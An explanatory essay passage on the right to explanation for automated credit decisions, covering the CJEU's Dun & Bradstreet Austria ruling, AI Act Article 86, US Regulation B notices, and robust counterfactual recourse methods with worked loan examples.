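An Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. She asked for an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

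The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent showed her credit as very good, but the refusal was based on the opposite assessment. An expert appointed by a Viennese court said she should receive the data about her, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also included a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

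In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must show them which of their data was used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

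The CJEU added that, for profiling like this, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The judgment allows the national court to accept such an answer but doesn't require one, or provide a way to choose between several.

A single counterfactual might not even meet the Court's other requirement. "The bank would have approved you with 11,600 more in income" is true for our loan applicant, but it doesn't show that the bank also used her debt and her time in the job. A list showing, for each feature, the change that would have been enough on its own for approval would come closer to meeting the requirement, but it would be longer.

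The Court based the right on people's need to understand a decision in order to contest it, and this affects which counterfactuals are useful. A counterfactual that changes a person's age is no use as recourse, but it may be what she needs if she suspects discrimination. A program that leaves age out of its search will never produce that counterfactual.

A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this. Counterfactuals usually reveal less than the formula, but several together can reveal a lot. If our applicant knew that the score was a weighted sum, and how far each feature would have to change on its own to get her the loan, she could work out the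 relative weights.

### A right that may not be usable yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The wording doesn't require a counterfactual. The right covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could cover a loan officer's decision that relies on a score.

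On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, which reproduces the amended text, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) both still give that as the Act's general date of application. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows.

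In practice, it may not help anyone yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. The amended Article 111 also says that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this excludes every credit-scoring system in use today until at least December 2027, and for longer if its design stays the same. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

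The opposite reading is also possible, because the recitals describe this grace period mainly as relief for providers, the companies that supply the systems, whereas Article 86 binds the organisations that use them. Until someone settles the question, the GDPR looks like the safer basis for challenging a fully automated refusal.

### Four reasons at most

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the text quoted in the forum thread *Reg B adverse action*, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

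In its official comment on the rule, in the version online in August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so the rule requires fidelity as well as favouring compactness. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the key factors that lowered it, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. The article adds that the notices help protect applicants against discrimination.

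A list of principal reasons shows the applicant what counted against her, but not how much change would have been enough. Suppose the bank finds her reasons by comparing her with a typical borrower who only just got a loan. That borrower earns 42, owes 10, has been in the job for 20 months and scores exactly 1.5, 0.58 more than she does.

| Feature | Applicant | Typical borrower | Score lost by comparison | Change that would be enough alone |
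|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months in job | 6 | 20 | 0.28 | 29 more |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | 0.20 | 5.8 less |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 0.10 | 11.6 more |

The notice would list her short time in the job first and her income last, but by $L_1$ distance, earning more was the closest counterfactual and staying longer in the job was the furthest. If she matched the typical borrower on the first two reasons listed, her score would be 1.40 and the bank would refuse her again.

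The list is therefore closer to a contrastive explanation than to a counterfactual one, and it depends on the borrower chosen for the comparison. If the typical borrower earned 60, income would come first. A notice that gave only the feature names would leave out both the comparison and the amounts.

Bank examinations provide some evidence from practice. *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* (Collazo, 2023) reports that violations of Regulation B were among the most common that examiners cited at the state banks the Federal Reserve supervises. But Regulation B covers more than refusal notices, and a notice can comply without being useful. Someone with access to a lender's model could test a notice's usefulness directly by checking whether fixing the listed reasons would have changed the decision.

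### When the bank retrains its model

Suppose our applicant gets a raise of 11,600, but the bank has meanwhile retrained its model on newer data. An extra 1,000 in income now adds 0.046 to the score instead of 0.05. If we ignore the time that has passed, she scores 1.29 and the bank refuses her again.

The counterfactual was still a correct explanation of the first decision, but it failed as recourse. The CJEU's wording concerns what *would have* led to a different result, so it applies to the old model and not to the next one.

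Methods for *robust recourse* try to prevent this by finding a change that works even if the model shifts somewhat. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, look for the changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lVert w-w_0\rVert_p\le\alpha}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x'),1\big)+\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert_1\Big].$$

$w_0$ stands for the current model's weights, $w$ for the weights after retraining, $\alpha$ for the most the weights may change, and 1 for approval. As in Wachter and colleagues' search, the total combines a loss, $\ell$, with a distance, but here a larger $\lambda$ keeps the distance smaller. The program computes the total for the worst model that retraining could produce within the limit, and searches for the lowest such total, called the *price*.

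The answer depends on how the limit works. If we divide each of our applicant's features by its range, the weights in her bank's model become 5 for income, −4 for debt and 2.4 for months. Suppose she wants to guarantee approval by raising only her income.

| Possible change in the weights | Rise in income needed |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| 0.4 in total ($L^1$ limit) | 16.1 |
| 0.4 for every weight at once ($L^\infty$ limit) | 19.1 |

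Under the $L^1$ limit, the worst retraining takes the whole 0.4 off the weight for income, because income is her largest feature after scaling. So with $d$ features, the program has to consider only $2d$ worst cases, one for each weight going up and one for each going down. It solves a simple problem for each and keeps the answer with the lowest price. Kyaw and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible answer for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

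The theorem is stated for every finite $p$, but the argument seems to work only for $p=1$. With an $L^2$ limit of 0.4 and an income of 56.1, spreading the change over all three weights would lower our applicant's score by 0.26, while changing only the income weight would lower it by 0.22. The worst case is then not among the $2d$ cases that the program considers. The price comparisons use $L^1$ and $L^\infty$, so this doesn't undermine them.

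### What robustness costs

Kyaw and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 German credit records and 1,159 small-business loans from California. The table shows the method's average price under small and large $L^1$ limits.

| Data and model | $\lambda$ | Price, $\alpha=0.1$ | Price, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Business loans, logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
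| German credit, neural network | 0.7 | 1.60 | 4.25 |
| Business loans, neural network | 0.1 | 1.12 | 3.17 |

Guarding against a larger change to the model increased the effort required of applicants by about a fifth to a quarter for logistic regression, but nearly tripled it for the neural networks. For a neural network, the program first approximates the model near the applicant with a linear one, so the proof that its solution is optimal no longer applies.

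ROAR, an earlier method that searches step by step, had prices 21% to 2,500% higher for logistic regression under the same $L^1$ limit. Switching to an $L^\infty$ limit and the best method for it raised the price by 14% to 210% for logistic regression, and to about 20 times its $L^1$ level or more for neural networks. Some increase is inevitable because an $L^\infty$ limit allows every change that an $L^1$ limit of the same size does, and many more, so the lower price under the $L^1$ limit partly reflects a weaker guarantee.

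These comparisons are all between robust methods, so they don't show how much harder robust advice is to follow than ordinary advice. The measure they use also combines the loss with the distance, and only the distance reflects the change the applicant has to make.

Kyaw and colleagues therefore also plotted distance against validity, which they define as the probability that the advice leads to approval. For logistic regression on the business loans, their method could reach a validity of 1 even against the worst model, while ROAR couldn't. They also tried a model trained on a later version of the data, which is closer to what a bank does when it retrains. On that model, their method did best at high validity, but the $L^\infty$ version of ROAR did better at low validity. For neural networks, no method reached a validity of 1 against the worst model.

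Robustness also made the counterfactuals less sparse. All the methods changed more features when the model could change more, and the number rose most for ROAR. When $\lambda$ was very small, ROAR seemed to change every feature, while the optimal methods changed at most one or two more than before. None of the methods penalized changing extra features.

The limit on how far the weights can shift can determine which feature to change. If the weights in the bank's model could shift by 1.2 in total, income would become too unreliable, and the closest safe change for our applicant would be to owe 10.6 less.

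While searching, none of these methods accounts for limits on what people can change. Kyaw and colleagues corrected the answers afterwards by choosing one valid category for each categorical feature and, for the German data, letting age rise by at most two years. On those data, the correction prevented the methods from reaching the highest validity. One of the features combines sex with marital status, and the correction they describe ensures that the chosen category exists, but not that the applicant could move into it.

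A bank would also have to choose $\alpha$. It could estimate a limit from how much its model's weights moved in past retrainings, but a sudden change in the economy might exceed it. Whatever limit the bank chooses, robust recourse puts the burden of its uncertainty on the applicant. She has to earn 16,100 more instead of 11,600 to guard against a retraining that may never happen. The bank could instead promise to judge her next application by the old model for a fixed period. The smaller raise would then be enough, and the bank would bear the risk of lending to someone it would refuse under the new model.
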